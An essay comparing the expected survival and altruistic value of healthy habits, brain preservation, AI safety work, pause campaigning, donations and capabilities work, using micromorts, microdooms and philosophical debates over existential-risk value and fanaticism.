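*Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis* starts from the belief, common among effective altruists, that AI could transform the world within 50 to 100 years and may let people live indefinitely. If so, a young person should care far more about avoiding small risks of sudden death, such as car crashes, than they otherwise would.

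In a comment on *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, its author used skiing as an example. A day's skiing carries a risk of about one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. For someone who expects to live a million years after AGI, that is an expected loss of about a year of later life, and the author didn't value a day's skiing that much.

The example leaves out the chance that the person never gets the long life. The next table includes it, using the simulation's 43% chance of living to see ageing solved.

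| Life expected if ageing is solved | Expected loss from one micromort |
|---|---|
| Ordinary life only (50 more years at age 30) | 26 minutes |
| 770 years | 2.9 hours |
| 1,400 years (Bostrom) | 5.3 hours |
| 1 million years | 5 months |

Gustafsson and Kosonen get the 770-year figure in *Prudential Longtermism* by assuming that people stop ageing but keep a 30-year-old's 0.13% yearly risk of death. To live a million years on average, a person could face only about one micromort a year from all causes. One day of skiing a year, at today's risk, would halve that life expectancy, so the million-year figure assumes an almost perfectly safe world. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a day of skiing shortens it by about five hours, which a keen skier might gladly accept.

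Another commenter thought even a million years was far too low and suggested starting at 10^20. At that figure, hardly any risk would be worth taking for pleasure, but Karnofsky warned against multiplying by such enormous, speculative stakes.

The argument is also weaker for people who care less about distant years. Suppose AI arrives in ten years with the simulation's odds, and a 30-year-old values each year 3% less than the one before. Their future is then worth about 22 of today's years, compared with 26 in a world without advanced AI, because the risk of dying when AI arrives takes away more value than the later centuries add. They therefore have slightly less reason to avoid risks such as skiing than they would in a world without advanced AI.

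Zerner (2021), in *How much should we value life?*, estimated that the risk of dying on the road costs a driver about $250 a year, using the usual value of $10 million for a life. For someone who expects to live 10,000 years, he put the cost at about $25,000 a year and concluded that driving probably wasn't worth it. The $250 figure implies a yearly risk of 25 in a million, which is too low for an average young American. In 2024, traffic killed 7,071 of the roughly 46 million Americans aged 25 to 34, or about 150 in a million. That raises the ordinary cost to about $1,500 a year, though it should be lower for a sober, careful driver. Figures as large as $25,000 are hard to use as prices because few people could pay them, but they do suggest spending more on safety than most people do.

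People can put off most decisions about the distant future until they know whether very long lives will become possible, but they need to stay alive while they wait.

For someone who also cares about other people, avoiding every micromort can be a mistake. The simulation's author imagined a safety researcher who loves skiing and works better because of it. One micromort shortens the researcher's remaining career by a millionth on average, which is 36 seconds if that career is five years, or 10,000 hours. A day of skiing that adds even a minute of useful work therefore increases the amount of safety research the researcher can expect to do.

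### Can healthy living add a percentage point?

The simulation's author guessed that healthy living raises a person's chance of survival by about one percentage point, or 10,000 micromorts. The gain can't exceed the person's chance of dying before advanced AI arrives, so the guess depends on their age and the arrival date.

| Arrival of advanced AI | Chance of dying first, aged 30 | Cut needed to gain one point | Chance of dying first, aged 75 | Cut needed to gain one point |
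|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 0.7% | Impossible | 15.8% | 6% |
| In 10 years | 1.6% | 61% | 37.5% | 3% |
| Current Metaculus forecast | 5% | 20% | 29% | 3% |

(The first two rows use the life tables from Arias and colleagues, and the last uses men's death rates.)

The guess was reasonable for its author in 2023, who had a 10% chance of dying before AGI and needed to cut that risk by only a tenth. Forecasts now put AGI earlier, which makes the same gain much harder for young people. Under the Metaculus forecast, good habits would help a 30-year-old mostly in the unlikely case that AI takes many decades to arrive.

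The causes of death also limit what diet and exercise can do over the next ten years. Accidents, suicide and homicide killed about 78,000 Americans aged 25 to 44, according to CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024*. That is half of all deaths at those ages, based on the totals in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026). Among people 65 and over, accidents cause only about 3% of deaths.

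Younger adults' risk of dying is also falling. Ahmad and colleagues report that the death rate fell by 11% at ages 25 to 34 and by 4% at ages 35 to 44 between 2024 and 2025, so there are slightly fewer deaths for good habits to prevent.

### Four ways to lower the risk

Most studies of habits and death report a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups. A ratio of 0.69 for exercise means that active people die at 69% of the rate of inactive ones. If S is the usual chance of surviving ten years and h is the hazard ratio, the new chance of dying is

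1 − S^h.

For the 75-year-old, S is about 0.625, so a ratio of 0.69 lowers the ten-year risk from 37.5% to 27.7%, a reduction of 98,000 micromorts. For the 30-year-old, the calculations below apply the ratios for smoking and exercise only to the half of the risk that comes from disease.

| Change | Gain over 10 years, aged 30 (micromorts) | Gain over 10 years, aged 75 (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|
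| A smoker quits | 7,000 | 140,000 |
| An inactive person becomes active | 2,500 | 98,000 |
| A person of average activity moves into the most active quarter | 1,300 | 49,000 |
| Treatment prevents a fifth of deaths from heart disease and stroke | 370 | 18,000 |
| A person halves their risk of dying in traffic | 700 | 500 |

All the rows start from average death rates, although smokers and inactive people differ from the average in other ways too.

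**Smoking.** *Smoking Cessation and Short- and Longer-Term Mortality* (Cho, Brill and colleagues, 2024) combined data from four countries. *Comparison of all-cause mortality risk factors in a population-based cohort study* gives Cho and colleagues' hazard ratios for current smokers, compared with people who never smoked, as 2.8 for women and 2.7 for men. The table uses 2.75 and assumes that quitting removes half of the extra risk, averaged over the ten years. That seems about right, since Cho and colleagues found that smokers lose 12 or 13 years of life, and that people who had quit for less than three years avoided about five years of that loss, while those who had quit for ten or more avoided about ten.

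The figure for the 30-year-old is probably too high, because smoking does most of its damage later. It is also too high for light smokers. A US study found that people who smoked fewer than 20 cigarettes a day had a 54% higher risk of death than non-smokers, which would reduce the gain at 30 to about 2,200 micromorts.

**Exercise.** The ratio of 0.69 comes from *Associations Between Exercise Training, Physical Activity, Sedentary Behaviour and Mortality*, a review of earlier meta-analyses. The smaller change uses *Daily physical activity volume, intensity, and accumulation patterns*, a German study that measured people's movement and followed them for about eight years. A moderate amount of exercise seems to bring most of the benefit. In *Physical activity trajectories and accumulation over adulthood*, people who stayed active at about the minimum recommended level had a 40% lower risk of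 death than people who stayed inactive. People who did twice that amount had a 46% lower risk.

The minimum amount of exercise is about 150 minutes a week, or 1,300 hours over ten years. If that averts 2,500 micromorts, each hour of exercise adds about 50 minutes to a 30-year-old's life expectancy, assuming an ordinary lifespan. With the simulation's 43% chance of living another 1,400 years, each hour adds about ten hours.

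**Blood pressure.** Heart disease and stroke cause about 11% of deaths at ages 25 to 44, so even perfect treatment could avert fewer than 2,000 micromorts over ten years for the average 30-year-old. From age 65, these diseases cause about 30% of deaths. The one-fifth figure in the table is only an illustration, and someone with very high blood pressure could gain much more.

**Driving.** CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024* attributes about 9% of deaths at ages 25 to 44 to traffic. Avoiding roads entirely would therefore avert about 1,400 micromorts over ten years. Accidental poisoning, including drug overdoses, causes about 21% of deaths at those ages. That risk is very unevenly spread, so a person who doesn't use dangerous drugs has already avoided most of it.

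Suicide also kills more people aged 25 to 44 than traffic crashes do. One reader of *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis* once took the argument for a very long life seriously enough to cut out refined carbohydrates and exercise more, mainly to protect their brain. They later cared less about preserving themselves and prioritized their mental health. For many young people, prioritizing mental health may be the better choice even if survival is the only goal.

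Becoming active, treating their blood pressure and driving more safely could lower a 30-year-old non-smoker's risk of dying over ten years by at most about 3,600 micromorts, or about a third of a percentage point. Quitting could lower a heavy smoker's risk at the same age by nearly a full point, and exercise alone could lower a 75-year-old's by several points, if the hazard ratios reflect the causal effects of these habits.

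### Do these habits cause longer lives?

The evidence is strongest for smoking. Normand (2024) notes in *Questioning a Sensible Result* that researchers generally can't assign such behaviours at random, so they have to compare people who chose differently. But the risk falls as one would expect if smoking were the cause. In a German study, *Smoking history, eligibility for lung cancer screening and risk of death*, men who quit before 30 and women who quit before 40 had no significant excess risk of death from causes other than lung cancer. Men who quit after 60 still had 1.86 times the risk of men who never smoked, compared with 2.40 times for recent smokers. Quitting late therefore helps, though the 75-year-old's true gain may be smaller than the table shows.

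The exercise figures are more doubtful. Ill people move less, which makes inactivity look more dangerous than it is, especially in old age. People with more money and free time also find it easier to exercise. *Assessing the causal impact of leisure-time physical activity and screen time* notes that there are no comprehensive trials of how exercise affects death rates in the general population. In *Cardiorespiratory fitness in adolescence and premature mortality*, Ballin, Nordström and colleagues (2025) compared siblings, who share much of their background, and looked at outcomes that fitness shouldn't affect. They found widespread bias in the link between fitness in youth and early death.

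If only half of the association is causal, becoming active lowers the risk of death by about 1,300 micromorts at age 30 and 47,000 at age 75. The largest total gain for the young non-smoker then drops to about a quarter of a percentage point, while the 75-year-old still gains nearly five points.

### Preserving the brain

Cryonics is the backup for people who die before advanced AI arrives. Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that make its water harden like glass when cooled, instead of forming ice crystals, and store it in liquid nitrogen. People in the future might scan the brain and run it as a computer simulation instead of reviving it.

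Scientists disagree about whether this could work. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite a 2015 study that claimed progress in preserving long-term memory in worms. That is encouraging, but a worm's nervous system is tiny, and nobody has revived a preserved human brain. For a person to benefit, all of the following have to happen:

1. Technicians reach the body before the brain decays.
2. The process preserves whatever makes the person who they are.
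3. An organisation keeps the brain cold until revival is possible.
4. Advanced AI arrives without destroying the stored brains or the society looking after them.
5. Someone develops the means of revival and chooses to use it on this person.
6. The revived person is the same one, in the sense that matters to them.

The last condition is partly philosophical. Many philosophers think that survival depends on psychological continuity, which usually includes memory. On that view, being revived without memories would be as bad as death. Others think survival only requires the same physical brain to continue. They could accept the loss of memories, but might not regard a computer copy as themselves.

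Opinions differ so much because the probabilities of the six conditions are multiplied together. If each condition has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the total is 26%. At 60% each, it is 5%. The cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle puts the chance above 85%, but Zerner notes that this assumes good preservation, no dystopia and working nanotechnology. Someone who gives each of those three an even chance would get about 11%. One sceptic put the chance at a few percent and called this the consensus, but another commenter asked whose consensus it was. All these estimates are opinions, since there are no recorded successes to base them on.

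A hostile AI would kill preserved people along with everyone else. This is a common objection to preservation, but it applies equally to exercising to stay alive. A 25% risk that advanced AI is hostile when it arrives reduces the value of both by a quarter.

Whether preservation works also depends on how someone dies. Someone killed in a crash or by an overdose may lie undiscovered for hours, so preservation is least likely to work for many of the deaths that threaten a 30-year-old. Old people more often die slowly, with time to prepare, but strokes and Alzheimer's disease, which cause about 11% of deaths from age 65 onwards, can damage the brain before it is preserved. *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis* suggests that avoiding sudden death may matter more than a healthy lifestyle, because preservation might rescue people from slow deaths. This holds only if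 preservation is likely to work, since at a 5% chance of revival a slow death is nearly as bad as a sudden one.

The same 5% gives a rough limit on how much it is worth paying for preservation. If preservation can't help with the half of young people's deaths that come from injury, suicide and homicide, or with old people's deaths from stroke and Alzheimer's, then ten years of cover is worth about 400 micromorts to the 30-year-old and 17,000 to the 75-year-old. At $10 million per life, or $10 per micromort, that makes it worth at most about $4,000 and $170,000. Someone who expects a revived life to last for centuries might pay much more.

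### The risk that remains

None of these actions changes the risk at arrival or the arrival date. Suppose advanced AI comes in exactly ten years, with a 25% risk. Removing every ordinary cause of death until then would raise the 30-year-old's chance of living past its arrival only from 73.8% to 75%, but the 75-year-old's from 46.8% to 75%. Other people's chances would stay almost the same, though careful driving also protects other road users, and quitting smoking protects the smoker's family from secondhand smoke.

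## The actions ranked for selfish and altruistic people

The estimates so far use different arrival dates and levels of risk. To compare them, suppose that advanced AI will arrive in ten years with a 25% risk, and that each year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point. The own-survival columns show the change, in micromorts, in a person's chance of living past the arrival.

| Action | Microdooms averted | Shift in arrival date | Own survival, aged 30 | Own survival, aged 75 | Lives saved among people now alive |
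|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job in AI safety | 4 | None | +4 | +2.5 | 32,000 |
| Two years campaigning for a pause | 1 | 53 minutes later | +0.8 | −3 | 3,300 |
| $5,000 for safety research | 0.03 | None | +0.03 | +0.02 | 250 |
| One vote in a close race | 0.0003 | 1 second later | About 0 | About 0 | 1 |
| Healthy living | 0 | None | +1,800 | +35,000 | 0.002 to 0.035 |
| Brain preservation | 0 | None | +400 | +17,000 | 0.0004 to 0.017 |
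| Five years of capabilities work | −1 | 53 minutes earlier | −0.8 | +3 | −3,300 |

The safety job figure is for a capable person who enters the field soon, and it accounts for the chance that someone else would have done the work. The capabilities figure doesn't account for that chance or for limits on computing power, so it is an upper limit. For a non-smoker aged 30, healthy living means exercise, blood pressure treatment and safer driving, while at 75 it means only exercise. Both figures assume that only half of the measured benefit of exercise is real. Preservation is assumed to have a 5% chance of working. The donation figure is based on the price of $160,000 per microdoom, without Karnofsky's adjustment, because the safety job figure doesn't include that adjustment either.

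Changing AI's arrival date affects the 75-year-old more here than in the earlier sections, because they will be 85 when AI arrives and have a roughly 8% chance of dying each year.

### Counting only one's own life

A person who averts 30 microdooms, a middling figure from the 2023 models, lowers their own risk of death by about 30 micromorts, which is about the risk a 30-year-old ordinarily faces in nine days. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* contains a guess that healthy living is worth one percentage point, or 10,000 micromorts, about 330 times as much.

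The newer figures are lower for both actions, and the gap is slightly wider. Healthy living is now worth about 450 times as much as the safety job to a 30-year-old, and about 14,000 times as much to a 75-year-old. For the 30-year-old, healthy living averts about half a micromort a day, so eight days of it improve that person's own chance of survival as much as the safety job does in total.

A selfish 30-year-old should therefore rank healthy living first, followed by brain preservation, safety work and campaigning for a pause. Capabilities work comes last, below doing nothing. For a selfish 75-year-old, healthy living and brain preservation are still far ahead. Safety work and capabilities work are about equal, although limits on computing power would cut the benefit of capabilities work to about one micromort. Campaigning for a pause comes last because it makes the 75-year-old wait longer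 for advanced AI.

Whether preservation or exercise ranks first depends on the chance that preservation works. Preservation ranks first if that chance is above about 10% at age 75, or above about 23% at age 30.

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the prospect of a very long life justifies taking greater risks with AI, but this matters little for a selfish person's own choice of work. Even for a 75-year-old, five years of capabilities work adds at most three micromorts. That person would have to bring advanced AI forward by more than a year to gain as much as exercise offers.

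Very influential people are an exception. For a 30-year-old, safety work beats healthy living only if it averts more than about 1,800 microdooms. In the skewed 2023 model, corrected for diminishing returns, about two of the 350 people in the field averted that many. Someone who could make the leading developer wait two or three days just after AGI became possible might also do so, on Bostrom's assumptions about how fast the risk would fall.

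For everyone else, the effect on their own survival is too small to be a reason to choose one job over another. After accounting for replaceability, an average year of work in AI safety averts about 0.35 microdooms. At $10 per micromort, that is worth about $3.50 to the person doing the work. A selfish person would take a larger pay cut only if they would enjoy the job more. Averting a microdoom through donations costs $160,000, so donating for one's own safety makes sense only for someone who values their own life at $160 billion or more.

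### How much a stranger's life has to count

Few people give strangers no weight at all. To find how much weight makes safety work as good as healthy living, let w be the value of a stranger's life as a fraction of one's own. Averting 30 microdooms saves 240,000 people in expectation and adds 0.00003 to one's own chance of survival. Healthy living adds 0.01, on the 2023 guess. The two are equal when

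240,000 × w + 0.00003 = 0.01,

which gives a w of about one 24-millionth. Someone who values their own life at $10 million should prefer the safety work if a stranger's life is worth more than 42 cents to them.

The next table repeats the calculation with other figures.

| Microdooms averted by safety work | Micromorts averted by healthy living | Weight at which they are equal | Price of a stranger's life |
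|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 (2023 guess) | 1 in 24 million | $0.42 |
| 30 | 1,800 (corrected, aged 30) | 1 in 136 million | $0.07 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 1 in 18 million | $0.56 |
| 4 | 35,000 (aged 75) | 1 in 910,000 | $11 |
| 0.13 | 1,800 | 1 in 580,000 | $17 |
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 1 in 44,000 | $225 |

The 0.13 in the fifth row comes from applying the most cautious treatment of donations to the safety job's 4 microdooms. That treatment uses Karnofsky's adjustment, with asteroid searches as the starting point, and assumes a 40% chance that the work does as much harm as it would otherwise do good. The last row uses the lowest estimate of the field's effect, which was a thousandth of the middle estimate.

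Even the last row requires little altruism. Someone who values their own life at the same $10 million and gives $5,000 to a health charity to save one person values that person's life at least 1/2,000 as much as their own. That is more than 20 times the weight in the last row.

Longer lives don't change this comparison much. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that if a person has more than an 8% chance of benefiting from a treatment that stops ageing, most of their expected years of life are more than a century away. But strangers would have access to the treatment too, so both sides of the comparison grow by about the same factor.

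### Everyone now alive

The last column of the first table gives the ranking under the person-affecting objective. Safety work comes first, then campaigning, the donation and the vote. Healthy living and preservation each save a small fraction of one life. Capabilities work comes last because it causes a net loss of about 3,300 lives.

It is uncertain whether safety work saves more people than campaigning. A skilled organiser with a better chance of success could save about 33,000 people, as many as the safety worker. If a year's delay lowers the risk by less than about 0.58 percentage points, campaigning causes deaths on balance, while capabilities work saves lives.

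The level of the risk matters even more. If it is 0.38%, as superforecasters estimated for extinction, and a year's delay would cut it by a tenth, the next safety worker averts about 0.3 microdooms, or roughly 2,000 deaths. A capabilities worker who brings AI forward by 53 minutes saves about 5,900 people on balance, because almost everyone survives its arrival. Limits on computing power reduce the number saved to between 1,500 and 2,000, which makes the two jobs about equally good. Someone who thinks the danger is this small has no clear reason to prefer safety work unless they care about future generations.

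An altruist could also spend money on reducing other dangers. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that reducing the risk of nuclear war could save a life for about $1,250, assuming a 40% chance of nuclear war this century, 5 billion deaths if one happens, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. Saving a life through AI safety costs about $20 before adjustments and $625 after the most cautious ones. AI safety looks far better at $20, but $625 is close enough to the nuclear estimate that a modest change in either would reverse the order.

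### What "dominates" means

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* concluded that for altruists, safety work "clearly trumps" the other actions. Safety work has a higher expected value than healthy living, but it doesn't meet the stronger standard that decision theory calls dominance, which requires an action to turn out at least as well as the alternative whatever the facts are, and better in at least one case.

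In four of a million equally likely futures, the safety worker's contribution saves everyone, while healthy living saves the 30-year-old's own life in about 1,800. Healthy living therefore has the better outcome far more often, and safety work saves more lives on average only because each of its four successes saves 8 billion people. If safety work can also do harm, it causes the catastrophe in some futures.

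No action in the table dominates all the others. Combining safety research with wearing a seat belt comes closest, because the combination does at least as well as safety research alone in almost every possible future and better in a few.

### Combining the actions

Most of these actions don't exclude each other, so their totals can mislead. A safety researcher can also exercise, vote and give money away, but has to divide their time and money among these actions.

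An hour of exercise saves a 30-year-old about 0.75 micromorts. An hour of average safety work saves, in expectation, about 1.4 people now alive, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and the same allowance for replaceability. For an altruist, the hour of work is worth far more. This isn't a reason for researchers to give up exercise, because most people can exercise in their free time.

Exercise also protects the researcher's future work, but only slightly. The recommended minimum takes about 1,300 hours over ten years and lowers the risk of dying in that time by about 0.13 percentage points. A death during those ten years would, on average, eliminate half of the 20,000 working hours, so exercise preserves about 13 hours of work. If the 1,300 hours come out of working time, exercise isn't worthwhile for the altruist unless fitness makes the researcher at least 6–7% more productive.

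A person can take a safety job, or keep a better-paid one and donate the difference. A year in the safety job averts 0.35 microdooms, which would cost a donor about $56,000 at the unadjusted price. If only one extra dollar in five leads to additional research, the donor has to give about $280,000 a year to match the job. The job is probably the better choice for someone with an ordinary salary and the right skills. A highly paid person with no aptitude for safety work may do more by donating.

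### Counting future generations

Under the impersonal objective, a microdoom is a millionth of everything that could still happen. Let r be the probability of an existential catastrophe and F the value of the future if people avoid one. If nothing of value remains after a catastrophe, the expected value of the future is

(1 − r) × F.

Lowering r by one in a million adds F/1,000,000, whatever the starting value of r. If survival would lead humanity's descendants to settle the Milky Way but go no further, averting one microdoom is worth about 300,000 star systems.

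For altruistic people, the ranking follows the column of microdooms averted: safety work first, then campaigning, the donation and the vote. Healthy living and preservation have almost no value, except when they keep someone alive to do useful work. Capabilities work is again last. Ordinary deaths during a delay matter little compared with the whole future, so campaigning remains worthwhile even if each year of delay lowers the risk by much less than 0.58 percentage points.

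The ranking is less certain if an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would also be valuable, as the EA Forum post on delay and utilitarianism suggested. If it would be worth 90% as much as a human civilisation, preventing an AI takeover would be worth a tenth as much as if the AI civilisation had no value. Healthy living would still be no better for the long-term future, but preventing catastrophes that leave no civilisation behind would become more valuable relative to AI safety.

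### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that F may be much smaller than people assume. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

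In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, however high the risk was. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, because the next is just as dangerous. An absolute reduction of one microdoom (one in a million) is worth a millionth of v/r, where r is the risk per century. It is therefore worth less when the risk is higher, although people often assume the opposite. At 20% risk per century, a microdoom is worth five millionths of a century, or 4.4 hours of human civilisation.

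Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century instead of only this one, the gain would still be just five-ninths of a century. The gain is larger if later centuries are more valuable. If the value of each century rises with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2%. A high risk therefore weakens the argument even more when the future could be very good.

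The change that helps most is to assume what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The next table shows the value, calculated with his formula, of averting one microdoom this century if the risk is 20% during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Value of one microdoom averted |
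|---|---|---|
| Forever | 20% | 4.4 hours of civilisation |
| 10 centuries | 0.1% | 5 days |
| 2 centuries | 0.1% | 29 days |
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 290 days |

(For a tenth off the risk in the third row, Thorstad's text gives a value of 160 centuries, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend and has a 64% chance of surviving it, so spending a lot on safety makes sense. The other is in danger for a year and has almost no chance of surviving, so they might as well enjoy the time they have left.

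He then examines three reasons to expect a short dangerous period (growing wisdom, rising wealth and settlements in space) and finds none of them convincing. Greater wealth might lead people to spend more on safety, but new safety technologies can bring new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

The objection doesn't change the order of the actions, because it reduces the value of averting each microdoom by the same factor. It mainly weakens the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly more important than every other good cause. Even with a constant 20% risk and today's population, averting a microdoom is worth 4 million years of life. That is more than 12 times the 320,000 years it is worth to people alive today, assuming they have 40 years left on average.

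### Is AI a danger that people face only once?

In his footnotes, Thorstad sets aside what may be the main reason to expect a short dangerous period. Advanced AI could be a hazard that humanity has to get through only once, and AI that people had learned to control might then protect them from pandemics and other threats. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper thought this omission made the argument a strawman. Another replied that it is unproven that a well-behaved AI would permanently fix everything, and that one paper can't settle every question about existential risk.

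Other critics question the constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that even a constant risk might be well below 0.1% a year, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that figure was at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. Humanity's expected survival time is 1,000 years at the higher rate and 10,000 at the lower, or 5,500 on average. That is about three times as long as the average of the two rates implies, because most of the expected future lies in the safer case.

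The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell makes a more general version of this point in *Rule high stakes in, not out*. He argues that one credible model with enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous, even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but gives a 1% chance to a future that lasts a million centuries on average. That 1% makes averting a microdoom worth about a year of civilisation instead of 4.4 hours.

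A commenter objected that giving a long future a 1% chance requires absurd confidence that the risk in distant centuries will be close to zero, but later withdrew the objection. The risk only has to fall to about 1/N in the Nth century, which is 1 in 1,000 in the thousandth. The chance of lasting N centuries then falls roughly as 1/N, slowly enough that the expected length of the future is infinite.

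Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that people have to argue for a 1% probability, not just assign it. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time. The optimistic scenario also combines strong claims that the risk is high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. If the long future in the example depended on three independent claims with a 1% chance each, it would add only 53 minutes to the value of a microdoom.

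Yetter-Chappell answered that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that Thorstad's paper had called the arguments for a safer future only "inconclusive", which isn't enough to show that the expected stakes are low. He is right about this, and Thorstad is right that the probability needs evidence. A 1% chance that the danger from AI mostly ends once people have learned to control it seems modest, but a 1% chance that humanity will then last a million centuries is much harder to defend.

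Thorstad also criticises the calculations themselves, arguing in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) that correcting three common errors lowers the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the future could be enormously valuable even if it is short, because a civilisation with very advanced technology might create an immense amount of welfare in little time.

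### Tiny chances of enormous value

Some people reject the impersonal ranking because it depends on small probabilities. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a certainty of modest value. One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Thorstad lists three proposed thresholds: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from Borel, and 5 in 10^16 from Bradley Monton.

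The safety job's 4 in a million is too small to count under Condorcet's rule but large enough under Borel's. The $5,000 donation, at about 3 in 100 million, counts only under Monton's. Condorcet's rule would also ignore some risks that people ordinarily guard against. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, note that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Ignoring small probabilities can also undermine group efforts. If each of 1,100 researchers dismissed their own contribution as too unlikely to matter, nobody would do the work that collectively lowers the risk by whole percentage points.

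Greaves and MacAskill therefore consider what society as a whole can do. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. At the low end of that estimate, each microdoom averted costs $100 million, two and a half times the $40 million benchmark from global health. At that price, AI safety is a better use of money than global health only if future generations count.

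Refusing to be fanatical also leads to problems. Suppose someone repeatedly accepts a 1% cut in their chance of winning a prize in return for a prize ten times as good. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 1,375 of them the chance of winning is one in a million. To avoid this, the person has to turn down one of the trades. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism also leads to stranger problems, such as rankings that depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. According to a *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position in which neither the tiny chance nor the safe option is a mistake.

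Attitudes to risk could even reverse the impersonal ranking. Pettigrew (2021), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that preventing extinction makes a long, miserable future more likely as well as a long, happy one. Suppose that a surviving humanity has a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +40. A risk-averse rule might instead start from the worst outcome and multiply the possible improvement by the square of its probability:

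−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2.

By that rule, extinction is slightly better than survival. Pettigrew presents this result as a challenge to people who prioritize the long-term future, and doesn't recommend extinction. The challenge is weaker for safety work that also makes miserable futures less likely. If such work raised the chance of the good future from 70% to 75%, survival would be worth +12.5 under the same rule.
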